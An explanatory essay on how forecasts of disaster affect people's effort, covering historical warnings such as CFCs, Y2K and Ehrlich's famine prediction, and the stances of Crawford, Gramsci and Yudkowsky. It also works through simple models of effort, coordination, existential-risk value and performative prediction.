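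### Two warnings that people heeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They predicted that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

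The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the world kept making the gases. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. In a UN-backed assessment in 2022, scientists projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

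This was mostly due to the warning, because CFCs were cheap, useful and safe to handle, and the threat to the ozone layer was the main reason to give them up. In 2009 scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled what would have happened if production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

The prediction alone, however, led to partial bans. The treaty came only after scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. It also helped that a few companies made most of the gases and could hope to sell the substitutes. Above all, the damage built up slowly enough for people to see it and respond, which may not be possible in an existential catastrophe.

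The year 2000 computer problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. In the 1990s, specialists warned that many programs would read "00" as 1900, and they feared failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems, at a cost commonly estimated at several hundred billion dollars worldwide, and very little went wrong when the year 2000 began.

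The Y2K bug was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and repair teams missed some errors. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The repairs must have prevented many other failures, some of them serious.

The Y2K warnings led people to fix a real fault, but the evidence that this prevented a collapse is weak. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had prepared much less, yet they also had few serious failures. Defenders of the effort reply that these places relied less on computers or used software that somebody else had already repaired, which is probably part of why they had so few. Even so, many organisations could perhaps have repaired only their vital systems in advance and fixed the others if they broke.

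### The famine that Ehrlich thought nobody could stop

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in that decade, but they killed millions at most. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food production has grown faster.

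Ehrlich's forecast is a weak example of a self-defeating warning. He had said that no programme could prevent the famines, so if new programmes did prevent them, he was wrong about the point that mattered for deciding what to do. His warning also came too late to have prompted the development of high-yield wheat, which the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working on in Mexico since the 1940s. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book appeared. Older fears of hunger did help that research get funding, so there is some support for the broader claim that famine warnings spurred better farming.

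Ehrlich's forecast might have done serious harm if governments had followed it. He favoured ending food aid to countries he judged to be beyond saving, including India. Cutting off the food could have caused the famine he expected and made him look right. Fear of overpopulation did harm people in India during the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government sterilised millions, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich's book did not cause that campaign on its own, but the campaign shows that a frightened government can act vigorously and still do the wrong thing.

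### False alarms and trust

Critics of doomsayers argue that each failed prophecy makes later warnings harder to believe, including true ones. This could happen in the engineer's town. The town is safer if she announces 80 percent than if she announces the accurate 50, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose she does, the river stays low, and from then on the townspeople believe only half of any figure an engineer announces. When her successor honestly announces 50 percent, they believe the chance is 25, which raises the chance of ruin to 65 percent.

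Worse, Jonas came close to recommending a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told to the public for its own good. He wondered whether leaders might one day need one to make people accept an austere life. Dinneen reads this as itself a frightening warning, meant to get people to change voluntarily before someone forced them to. That may be what Jonas intended, but people who suspect a noble lie have good reason to doubt scientists' later warnings.

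The usual reply to the charge of crying wolf is that an averted disaster looks just like a false alarm. Dupuy quotes Jonas on the "alarmists" whose predicted disasters don't happen: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

A warning may have prevented the disaster it predicted, but anyone whose prediction failed can claim this. Three tests help to judge such claims: whether other people could test the supposed cause of the disaster, whether anyone removed that cause after the warning, and what happened where nobody did. CFCs pass the first two tests, but the third depends on Newman's model because nobody can observe an Earth where CFC use continued unchecked. The computer fault also passes the first two, but the comparison with less-prepared countries gives reason to doubt how large the danger was.

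Some real false alarms are worth having, too. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million disaster, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. At a 2 percent chance, 49 out of 50 alarms will be false on average, but responding to all 50 will cost $50 million and prevent an average of $100 million in losses. This works only while precautions are cheap and people keep responding, which they are more likely to do if the forecaster said "2 percent" each time instead of predicting that the town would be destroyed. The drawback is that a 2 percent chance frightens fewer people than a prediction of certain disaster.

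## The case for working hopefully whatever the forecast

Kelly wants people to expect more of the future and Jonas wanted them to fear it more, but both hoped to raise effort by changing what people believe. Other writers think people can decide to work hard without changing their forecast. On this view, the engineer should report whatever risk her measurements support, and the townspeople should start digging without waiting for good news.

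### Crawford's two kinds of optimism

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and advocates progress, hesitated to call himself an optimist. He explains why in The Roots of Progress' *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, which distinguishes descriptive optimism, the expectation that things will go well, from prescriptive optimism, the decision to work for a good outcome. Crawford thinks descriptive optimism should depend on the facts about each subject. When he wrote, he was mildly optimistic about the fight against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. He treats prescriptive optimism as a choice he can make whatever the facts are.

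Descriptive optimism, the expectation that things will go well, can make people complacent on its own. Crawford thinks that people who have this expectation and also decide to work will make ambitious plans, and that people who expect the worst but work anyway will need grit.

But Crawford also calls prescriptive optimism "a belief about the nature of life, intelligence, and agency". That belief presumably includes the idea that effort can change things, which a fatalist denies. A person who expects a bad future can therefore still adopt Crawford's stance, but only if she thinks effort would improve the odds at least a little.

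Crawford's 2021 opinion piece *Why I'm a Proud Solutionist*, excerpted on his website, The Roots of Progress, urged people to be "fundamentally neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". The technology critic Evgeny Morozov had used "solutionism" as an insult for Silicon Valley's habit of treating everything as a fault to fix, and Crawford adopted the term. One review collected by World Wide Words gives the example of trying to catalogue everything because human memory is imperfect. Morozov's complaint also applies to Crawford's version, because people can be eager to solve problems without knowing which ones to solve, or how. Crawford condemns the forced sterilisations in India, but the officials who ordered them also thought they were pursuing a solution.

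Crawford's model solutionist is the chemist William Crookes, whose story he tells in The Roots of Progress' *Solutionism, part 1*. In 1898 Crookes warned that Europe would run short of wheat. Farmers were running out of new land, and at the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, demand would outgrow supply after 1931. Raising the yield to 20 bushels would meet demand for another thirty years but require 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year. Chile, the only large source, exported a tenth of that, and mining faster would exhaust its deposits within years.

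Crookes then asked chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air and sketched an electrical method. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed a different method on an industrial scale. Their process now supplies more than 99 percent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

Crookes got the date wrong. The harvest of 1931 set a record, largely because tractors and hardier wheat let farmers plough more land. He was right that the world would need artificial fertiliser, but he is an easy case for Crawford's view because he thought the solution was "clearly within view". He expected disaster if nobody acted and plenty if the chemists got to work, and acting on those forecasts takes no unusual resolve.

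Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico demanded more persistence. He started with little money and almost no staff. With a few assistants, he inspected hundreds of thousands of stalks and moved pollen by hand. By 1968 Mexican yields had more than tripled, from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500. He warned of a "Population Monster" in his Nobel speech, but he also said he was optimistic about humanity's future. His career shows that a person can be both alarmed and hopeful, but it doesn't show what people do when they have lost hope.

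### Romer's treehouse

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer describes complacent optimism as the feeling of a child waiting for presents. He contrasts it with conditional optimism, the feeling of a child who thinks she could build a treehouse if she had some wood, some nails and a few friends to help.

Romer was responding to a puzzle about natural resources. Over two centuries, people increased the amounts they extracted each year a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but prices did not rise in the long run. The economists Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff attribute this to innovation that kept making extraction cheaper. Progress seemed effortless, and people who think it is may conclude that they can relax. Romer argues instead that because progress depends on what people do, policy matters a great deal and small incentives can produce a lot of innovation.

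They can also produce harmful inventions, such as cheaper ways to extract coal and oil while nobody pays for the damage that burning them does to the climate. Romer therefore suggests a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low, with a firm commitment to raise it steadily. Inventors would begin work at once on ways to avoid paying it. He thinks that if governments adopt such policies, people can end extreme poverty and also reduce the harm they do to nature.

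His optimism is a forecast that things will go well if people do the necessary work. It answers complacency and fatalism equally well, but it offers less to someone who is already making the effort and still expects to fail.

Romer also thinks campaigners predict doom because they assume that pessimism spurs action, when it is more likely to produce "denial, procrastination, apathy, anger, and recrimination". He concedes that optimists can become complacent. But his essay offers no data on how people respond to optimistic or pessimistic messages, and resource prices cannot show this.

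### Gramsci's motto

People usually credit the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will" to the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Pessimism of the Will* (2020), he took it from the French writer Romain Rolland, who used it in a 1920 review of a novel by Raymond Lefebvre. Gramsci first used it that April, as the workers of Turin moved towards a general strike. In the passage the motto comes from, Rolland praised people who see through every illusion, yet can begin without hope and keep going without success.

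The strike failed, and Mussolini came to power in 1922. Two years later, Gramsci (1924), in *Against Pessimism*, described a "thick, dark cloud of pessimism" hanging over the ablest and most responsible members of his party, and thought it might be the greatest danger they faced. His worry is close to the claim that pessimism fulfils itself, and he based it on watching his own colleagues as an organiser. It also suggests that stance can't easily be separated from forecast, because these militants were already committed to the cause and the bad outlook was wearing that commitment down.

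Mussolini's government arrested Gramsci in 1926, and he spent most of his remaining years in prison. In a 1929 letter quoted in CounterPunch (2019), he told his brother Carlo that he was far from feeling beaten. He wrote that a man should find his moral strength in himself and so never fall into "those vulgar, banal moods, pessimism and optimism".

Gramsci went on filling notebooks in his cell. *Pessimism of the Intellect, Optimism of the Will*, a study of the late notebooks, finds in them a gloomy analysis of the authoritarian 1930s together with a strategy for the workers' movement. The analysis was useful to him because a strategy has to deal with the opponents it will actually meet. He died in 1937, aged 46, without seeing the revolution he had worked for. He had stayed resolute even when he had almost no reason to expect success in his lifetime, though few people have his temperament.

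Viewpoint Magazine complains that Gramsci's motto, taken out of its historical context, sounds like a poster on a classroom wall. The complaint is fair, because Gramsci was talking about a strike and a party. Someone who repeats his words without choosing anything to do adopts only the pessimism in them.

### Dignity and outs

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", that gave a darker forecast than Gramsci's but also a reason to keep working. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that people were not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and he expected everyone to die as a result. He said that doubling the chance of survival would only take it from 0 percent to 0 percent.

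Someone who works only when she can see success ahead would stop at this point. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance counts as a full step, however tiny the chance. A researcher who raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million can be proud of that, even though she will almost certainly die.

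Under Yudkowsky's definition, people gain dignity only by making survival more likely, so the aim hardly changes, and accepting death quietly earns no dignity. He changed the reward people look forward to, partly to protect their judgment. Someone who can't work without believing her plan will succeed has a strong motive to ignore evidence that it won't.

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends the same strategy with a different mindset. He took the post seriously, although it appeared on April Fool's Day, because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it at other times. But he found the phrase about dying with dignity depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and he did not want to feel like someone who has stopped fighting.

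He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit her losses will usually just lose more slowly. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, which players call her "outs", and prepare to draw one. Suppose she has one draw left, and 4 of the 40 cards in her deck would save her. She can prepare for those cards without believing that one is coming, and doing so gives her a 10 percent chance of winning, compared with none if she plays safe.

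A card player knows which cards could still win the game, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Ladish accepts this and says that people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as a promising line of research or a policy that slows the race between AI developers. Every defeat in the game is also equally bad, which is roughly right for extinction but wrong for most disasters. For example, a town that spends its whole budget on the one levee that might hold will have no money left for boats to evacuate people if the levee fails.

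Both men warn against comforting assumptions. A researcher might say that everyone is doomed if a certain problem has no solution, so she may as well assume it has one. If she does this with four problems, and each assumption has an independent 25 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 256. Her plan may be excellent if they are all true, but they almost certainly aren't. Yudkowsky added that such schemes often do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections and use up resources that better work needs.

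Ladish admits that talk of outs could encourage this mistake. He responds by separating merely comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any plan that works. If survival requires both a technical method and a treaty, a researcher can sensibly work on the method while thinking the treaty unlikely, but she should still include the treaty's poor chances in her forecast. And if her method would be dangerous without a treaty, she can't justify releasing it by assuming there will be one.

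### The climber and the shipowner

In *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895), the philosopher William James described a case in which belief helps: a mountaineer has climbed into a position that he can escape only by a terrible leap. He will probably jump well if he trusts himself, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is trembling, jump in despair and fall. Believing in her luck doesn't help a card player in this way, because belief cannot change the order of the deck.

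James defended such beliefs more generally in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that people may let their hopes decide a question that evidence cannot settle, provided that both answers are real possibilities for them, the choice is important, and they can't avoid making it. In one of his examples, a few bandits can rob a whole train of brave passengers because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists, before anyone backs him up. If each expected the others to resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would even try to rob trains.

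Some invented numbers show the limits of the climber's case. Suppose he has a 70 percent chance of landing safely if he thinks his chance is 70 percent, and a 30 percent chance if he thinks it is 30. Either belief would be accurate once he held it, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the gloomier one, and he may as well choose the one that gives him a better chance of surviving. But if he convinces himself that he can't fall, and his chance is still 70 percent, he is overconfident. He may be safer for it, but his belief is false and could also lead him to attempt unnecessary leaps.

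W. K. Clifford, a mathematician and philosopher, had already described the harm that kind of confidence can do. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), a shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects that it needs expensive repairs, but he reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is seaworthy. When the ship sinks, he collects the insurance.

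Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths, however sincere he was. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". James wrote *The Will to Believe* partly as a reply.

Clifford's rule seems too strict for the mountaineer, who has no way to test the leap and harms nobody by trusting himself. The shipowner, however, could have had the hull inspected. His confidence made the ship less safe because it led him not to pay for repairs, and other people bore the risk.

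An AI researcher who believes she can find a way to make a system safe is a little like the climber, since her confidence may keep her working through years of failure. An executive who believes his company's new system is safe enough to release is much more like the shipowner. The same person can hold both beliefs. A researcher who trusted her method long enough to develop it may later have to judge whether it works, and by then she will find it hard to be impartial, which is a good reason to have somebody else do the testing.

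### Resolving to do what will probably fail

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić offers a way to be confident without ignoring the evidence. He considers people who promise or resolve to do something despite good evidence that they may well fail, such as couples who vow to stay together for life when many marriages end in divorce, or smokers who resolve to quit when most attempts fail. If they believe they will succeed, they seem irrational, but if they don't, their promises seem insincere.

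Marušić answers that people can decide what they will do, rather than only predict it as a bystander would. If quitting is up to a smoker, she may decide to quit because she has good reason to, and then believe that she will. If she says only that she will probably smoke again, she is treating her smoking as if it were out of her control.

An obvious objection is that other smokers' failures are evidence about her too, since many of them were equally sincere. This evidence should at least affect how she tries to quit. A sensible smoker expects quitting to be hard, throws out her cigarettes and asks her friends for help. If she has tried and failed many times, it is also less clear that quitting is up to her in the way the argument requires.

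Even if Marušić is right about smokers, his argument covers only what is up to the person making the resolution. A townswoman can resolve to work on the levee every Saturday and believe that she will, but whether the levee holds also depends on the river and the other townspeople. She can be confident about her own work and rely on the engineer's forecast to judge whether the levee will hold, which makes Crawford's distinction more precise.

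### Whether resolve lasts

Working hard for something is consistent with not expecting it to happen. But the lives of people who recommend doing this give mixed evidence about whether people can keep it up for years.

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He had burned himself out to some degree, but he also gave a reason that depended on the forecast. He thought effort could move the chances further when they were near the middle. Even a person with plenty of resolve might ease off for that reason, since it is a judgment about where effort does the most good.

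His organisation, MIRI, carried on but changed its work. In its 2024 strategy, it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. After publishing a book on the danger in 2025, it was raising money again and planning projects unlike any it had tried before. A very dark forecast evidently didn't stop these people. But people who despair and take jobs elsewhere seldom leave a public record of it, so the groups still visible are a biased sample.

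One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the goal amounted to giving up emotionally, while another said the post had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment.

People can also announce that they have given up and then carry on. In 1970 Paul Ehrlich said that once further efforts were futile, people might as well look after themselves and their friends and enjoy the time they had left, and that for him this point would come in 1972. He was still arguing his case in a 2009 retrospective and in an interview for his book's fiftieth anniversary. What people say about hopelessness is a poor guide to what they will do, so it is difficult to measure the effect of pessimism by asking about it.

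### What leaders owe the public

If hope makes people work harder, a leader might inflate a forecast to encourage them, but that can worsen the other decisions they base on it. Suppose the mayor of the river town knows that its levee has a 40 percent chance of holding but announces 90 percent. The encouraged volunteers work harder and raise the real chance to 50 percent, but families who think they are safe stop preparing to leave. If a flood would kill 10 people in a prepared town and 200 in an unprepared one, the expected number of deaths is 6 with the honest forecast and 100 with the inflated one. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the inflated forecast could lead to fewer deaths.

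Lying also damages trust, as exaggerated warnings do. Yudkowsky argued that if good people lie to keep others calm, nobody can rely on them when a real chance appears and everyone has to act together. MIRI calls candid communication a good default, but Merton's bank run may be an exception, because an official who publicly discusses a bank's weakness may start the run that destroys it.

Winston Churchill both shared and withheld bad news in 1940. On 4 June he told the House of Commons that the defeat in France and Belgium was a "colossal military disaster", but promised that Britain would fight on. Later that month, German bombers sank the troopship *Lancastria*, killing thousands of people. Churchill kept the news out of the papers, explaining afterwards that they had enough disaster for that day. The public learned of it some five weeks later. Relatives had a strong claim to know sooner,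 but few other readers needed the news to protect themselves.

People who live below a weak levee need the forecast to decide where to sleep. Their mayor can tell them that the levee has a 40 percent chance of holding, and that without the volunteers the chance would be 25 percent. If he also wants to give people hope, he can join the volunteers working on the levee on Saturday.

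## When a darker forecast weakens the reason to act

Yudkowsky reduced his effort a little as his forecast darkened because he thought effort changed the chances of success most when they were neither very high nor very low. Many people would expect the opposite, since a bigger danger seems to call for more work. Which response is right depends on how effort changes the odds, whether other people have to help, how long the danger lasts and whether the forecast itself changes what happens. Small models with made-up numbers help separate these conditions.

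### When effort shifts the odds

Suppose the river town's levee will hold if it is higher than the worst flood, but nobody knows how high that flood will be. An extra row of sandbags makes the difference only if the water reaches that row and goes no higher. The row probably won't be needed if the levee already stands far above any likely flood, and it won't help if the levee is so low that the water will pour over the extra row too. It is most likely to matter when the town has about an even chance of staying dry.

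A common model of this uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1, and a 90 percent chance is odds of 9. The model assumes that a given amount of work adds the same amount to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) wherever the chances start. Work that adds 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

| Chance of success before the work | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
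|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |

The same work adds about 19 times as much to the chance of success when that chance starts at 50 percent as when it starts at 1 percent. It also adds much less at 90 percent than at 50, so well-founded confidence makes effort less useful, just as well-founded despair does. For small amounts of work, the gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting chance of success, so it is largest when p is one half.

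MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue, uses the same model to argue for abandoning some projects. An investor asks a security expert to help a company whose careless boss is building drones that trade goods. The investor argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. The expert replies that tactful advice might multiply the odds by five, but only from 1:1,000,000 to 1:200,000, which still rounds to 0.0 percent. She would think it worth trying to improve a project that started at 15 percent, where multiplying the odds by five would raise the chance to about 47 percent.

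The work may still be worth doing even when it helps much less. If a flood would kill 1,000 people, the work in the table saves about 6 lives on average when the town starts with a 1 percent chance of avoiding the flood, and about 122 when it starts with a 50 percent chance. Saving six lives justifies a lot of work. The dark forecast becomes a reason to stop only if the same people could save more than six lives another way, perhaps by clearing the road out of town.

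The model's result also depends on its assumption about effort. If a measure instead always removes a tenth of the existing risk, it cuts a 90 percent risk by 9 percentage points and a 10 percent risk by only 1, so a darker forecast gives a stronger reason to act. Vaccines work roughly like this, because a vaccine that prevents a fixed share of infections protects more people in a bad epidemic than in a mild one.

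The log-odds model better fits problems that people either solve or don't. Cotton-Barratt describes such a problem as having a threshold: nothing works until people have put in enough effort, and then the problem is completely solved. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, the expected chance of success rises smoothly with effort. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that the less people know about the threshold, the less likely it is that a little more work will decide the outcome. If a town knows it needs exactly 100 rows of sandbags and has 99, it can be sure that one more row will be enough. If the number it needs could equally be anything from 1 to 1,000, the hundredth row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference.

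Uncertainty can also give a pessimist more reason to work. Someone who is sure that the chance of success is 0.1 percent expects the work in the table to add about 0.06 of a percentage point. If she allows a 1 in 10 chance that she is wrong and the true figure is 50 percent, the same work adds about 1.3 points on average, about twenty times as much. Nearly all of that gain comes from the chance that she is wrong. In this model, a pessimist is justified in giving up only if she is very confident in a very dark forecast.

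### When the work needs a partner

In Kelly's argument about trust, paying for a shared levee made sense for each of the two towns only if it was more than 40 percent sure that the other would pay too. A simpler example shows how pessimism about the other side works. Two people can each pay 1 towards a project. If both pay, each receives 4, but if only one pays, that person loses the money. They decide at the same time, cannot sign a contract, and care only about their own gains.

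If one of them thinks the other will pay with probability q, paying brings her 4q − 1 on average, so she should pay only if q is more than 25 percent. Either expectation can therefore fulfil itself. If each expects the other to pay, both pay and each ends up 3 better off, but if each expects the other to hold back, neither pays, as with the towns. This can happen without anyone being foolish or timid. Grofman (1974) argued in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies* that both kinds of prophecy are compatible with people maximising their expected utility.

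Because of the threshold, growing pessimism can be harmless for a long time and then suddenly do a lot of damage. If each person's confidence in the other falls from 90 percent to 30, both still pay, but if it then falls to 20, both stop and they lose a combined gain of 6.

A gloomy forecast about the project itself raises the amount of trust each person needs in the other. If the project works only half the time even when both pay, each has to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will pay. If it would work less than 25 percent of the time, neither should pay even if she is certain the other will. They may give up in despair, but their pessimism has not fulfilled itself, because the project was a bad bet anyway.

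Larger groups can be more fragile. If a project needs all ten members of a group to contribute, each has to think there is a better than 25 percent chance that the other nine will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 86 percent likely to contribute. But in many real projects, the rest of the group can make up for a few people who don't contribute. This was also possible in an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which groups had to reach a joint target.

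The reasoning reverses when one contributor is enough. Suppose both people receive 4 as long as at least one of them pays. Paying then helps only if the other person doesn't, so each should pay only if she thinks the chance of the other paying is below 75 percent. Pessimism about the other person is now a reason to act, and trust encourages complacency. Someone who believes that nobody else will act should therefore be discouraged if her project needs everybody, but motivated if she could do the whole job herself.

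A guarantee can also lower the threshold. If a third party promises to refund half of any wasted payment, each person needs to be only about 14 percent sure that the other will contribute. With a full refund, any chance that the other will contribute is enough. The guarantor pays nothing if both contribute, which is also why deposit insurance can be cheap when it works.

### When the danger keeps coming back

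Neither of these models includes the long-term future, which gives many people their strongest reason to prevent extinction. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to examine how a high risk of extinction affects that reason. His later paper, *High risk, low reward*, lists some of the pessimistic forecasts he had in mind. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference put the risk of human extinction by then at 19 percent (the median estimate).

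The basic model assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. In every century there is the same risk of extinction, r, and extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life, compared with 999v at a risk of 0.1 percent.

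Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later risks. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk, r, has cancelled out, so halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is greater, people have more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, because the same danger returns in every later century. Someone who cared only about the present century would value the cut at frv, which does rise as the forecast gets darker.

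Pessimism weakens the reason to act if effort removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk instead of a fixed fraction of it. If v is the value of this century, cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent per century and 0.5v when it is 2 percent. Thorstad found that pessimism can also weaken the reason to act when the future grows more valuable. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a 20 percent risk but 50v at 0.2 percent. If every century is equally valuable, even a tenfold cut to the risk in all of them is worth only 45v to someone who starts from 20 percent.

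Many people who hold these dark forecasts also think that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, and Thorstad argues that the best way to hold both views is to believe in a "time of perils". The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilisations that acquire dangerous technology before they learn to control it, and that become much safer if they get through this period. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level for good. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then becomes:

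fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × (value of the safe future)

The term before the plus sign is never more than fv, so most of the value has to come from the safe future. Reducing the risk now raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by fr, but people must also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach that future, so the formula includes (1 − r)^(N−1). The next table uses this formula for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk later falls to 0.1 percent a century.

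| How long the danger lasts | Risk of 5% a century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 50% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 5v | 20v | 50v |
| 2 centuries | 4.8v | 16v | 25v |
| 10 centuries | 3.2v | 2.8v | 0.2v |

If the risk never fell, every entry would be 0.1v. (For a danger of 20 percent lasting two centuries, the text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v, but its formula and its own table give 16v.)

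A forecast of ten times the risk makes the same proportional cut in that risk ten times more valuable if the danger lasts one century, but much less valuable if it lasts ten. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so she has good reason to do a lot to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year, which he almost certainly won't survive, so he does better to enjoy the days he has.

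Thorstad doubts that the danger will be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. He thinks those who expect humanity to grow wiser are vague about how this would happen fast enough. He also considers a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. But that model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord put all natural risks at only about one in ten thousand for the next century.

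Advanced AI might also end the danger by helping people control other risks, a possibility that *High risk, low reward* mentions but sets aside. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this a central objection, arguing that people should give a non-trivial probability to reaching a state with almost no extinction risk. Even a small probability can greatly raise the value of reducing risk now. Suppose a person expects the risk to stay at 20 percent per century forever, except for a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 1 in 10,000 per century after two centuries. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, compared with 0.1v if she rules out the safer future.

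Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century may be too high for a safe future. A reader commenting on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that if the risk were independent each century, it would leave practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which the reader found absurd. If the later risk were one in a million instead, the person's 1 percent chance would make the cut worth about 160v. That very large value would depend almost entirely on a future she considers unlikely. This is legitimate if she goes by expected value, but many people are reluctant to base decisions on such small chances.

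Thorstad's model concerns how much a reduction in existential risk is worth. His university's headline, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), sounds like a different claim, that optimists will do more to prevent extinction. A pessimist who has never seen the model may work as hard as ever. The model also doesn't make efforts to reduce risk pointless, since Thorstad allows that some may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

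### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these calculations assume that the forecast itself doesn't affect the danger, but people may react once the forecaster publishes it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would alter the activity it predicted.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in work on election forecasts the same year, showed that a public forecast can still be accurate even when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain this result with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the announced figure and the vertical axis shows the outcome it produces, both from 0 to 1, so accurate announcements lie on the diagonal. An unbroken line from the left side of the square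 to the right must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one announcement will come true after people have reacted to it.

The engineer's forecast of 50 percent was such a point, because it became accurate once the townspeople had acted on it. One can find such points with simple algebra. Suppose the actual risk is 40 percent if she announces a risk of zero, and every 10 percentage points she announces prompt enough work to lower the actual risk by 3 points. Announcing a risk of b then produces an actual risk of 0.4 − 0.3b. An accurate announcement must satisfy b = 0.4 − 0.3b, so b is about 31 percent.

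Suppose that people in another town lose heart when they hear bad news, so that if the engineer announces a risk of b, the actual risk is 0.1 + 0.5b. The two are equal only when b is 0.2, so the only accurate announcement is 20 percent. If she announces 60 percent, the actual risk rises to 40 percent, which is less than she announced but twice what it would have been if she had announced 20. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a formula of this kind for cases in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast, as may happen with inflation.

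The two towns differ in the slope of the line. In the town that gets to work, a higher forecast lowers the actual risk, so the slope is negative and warnings are at least partly self-defeating. In the town that loses heart, the slope is positive, but pessimism only partly fulfils itself, because each extra point of forecast risk adds just half a point of actual risk. If the engineer there kept replacing her forecast with the risk it had produced, she would announce 60 percent, then 40, 30 and 25, gradually approaching 20.

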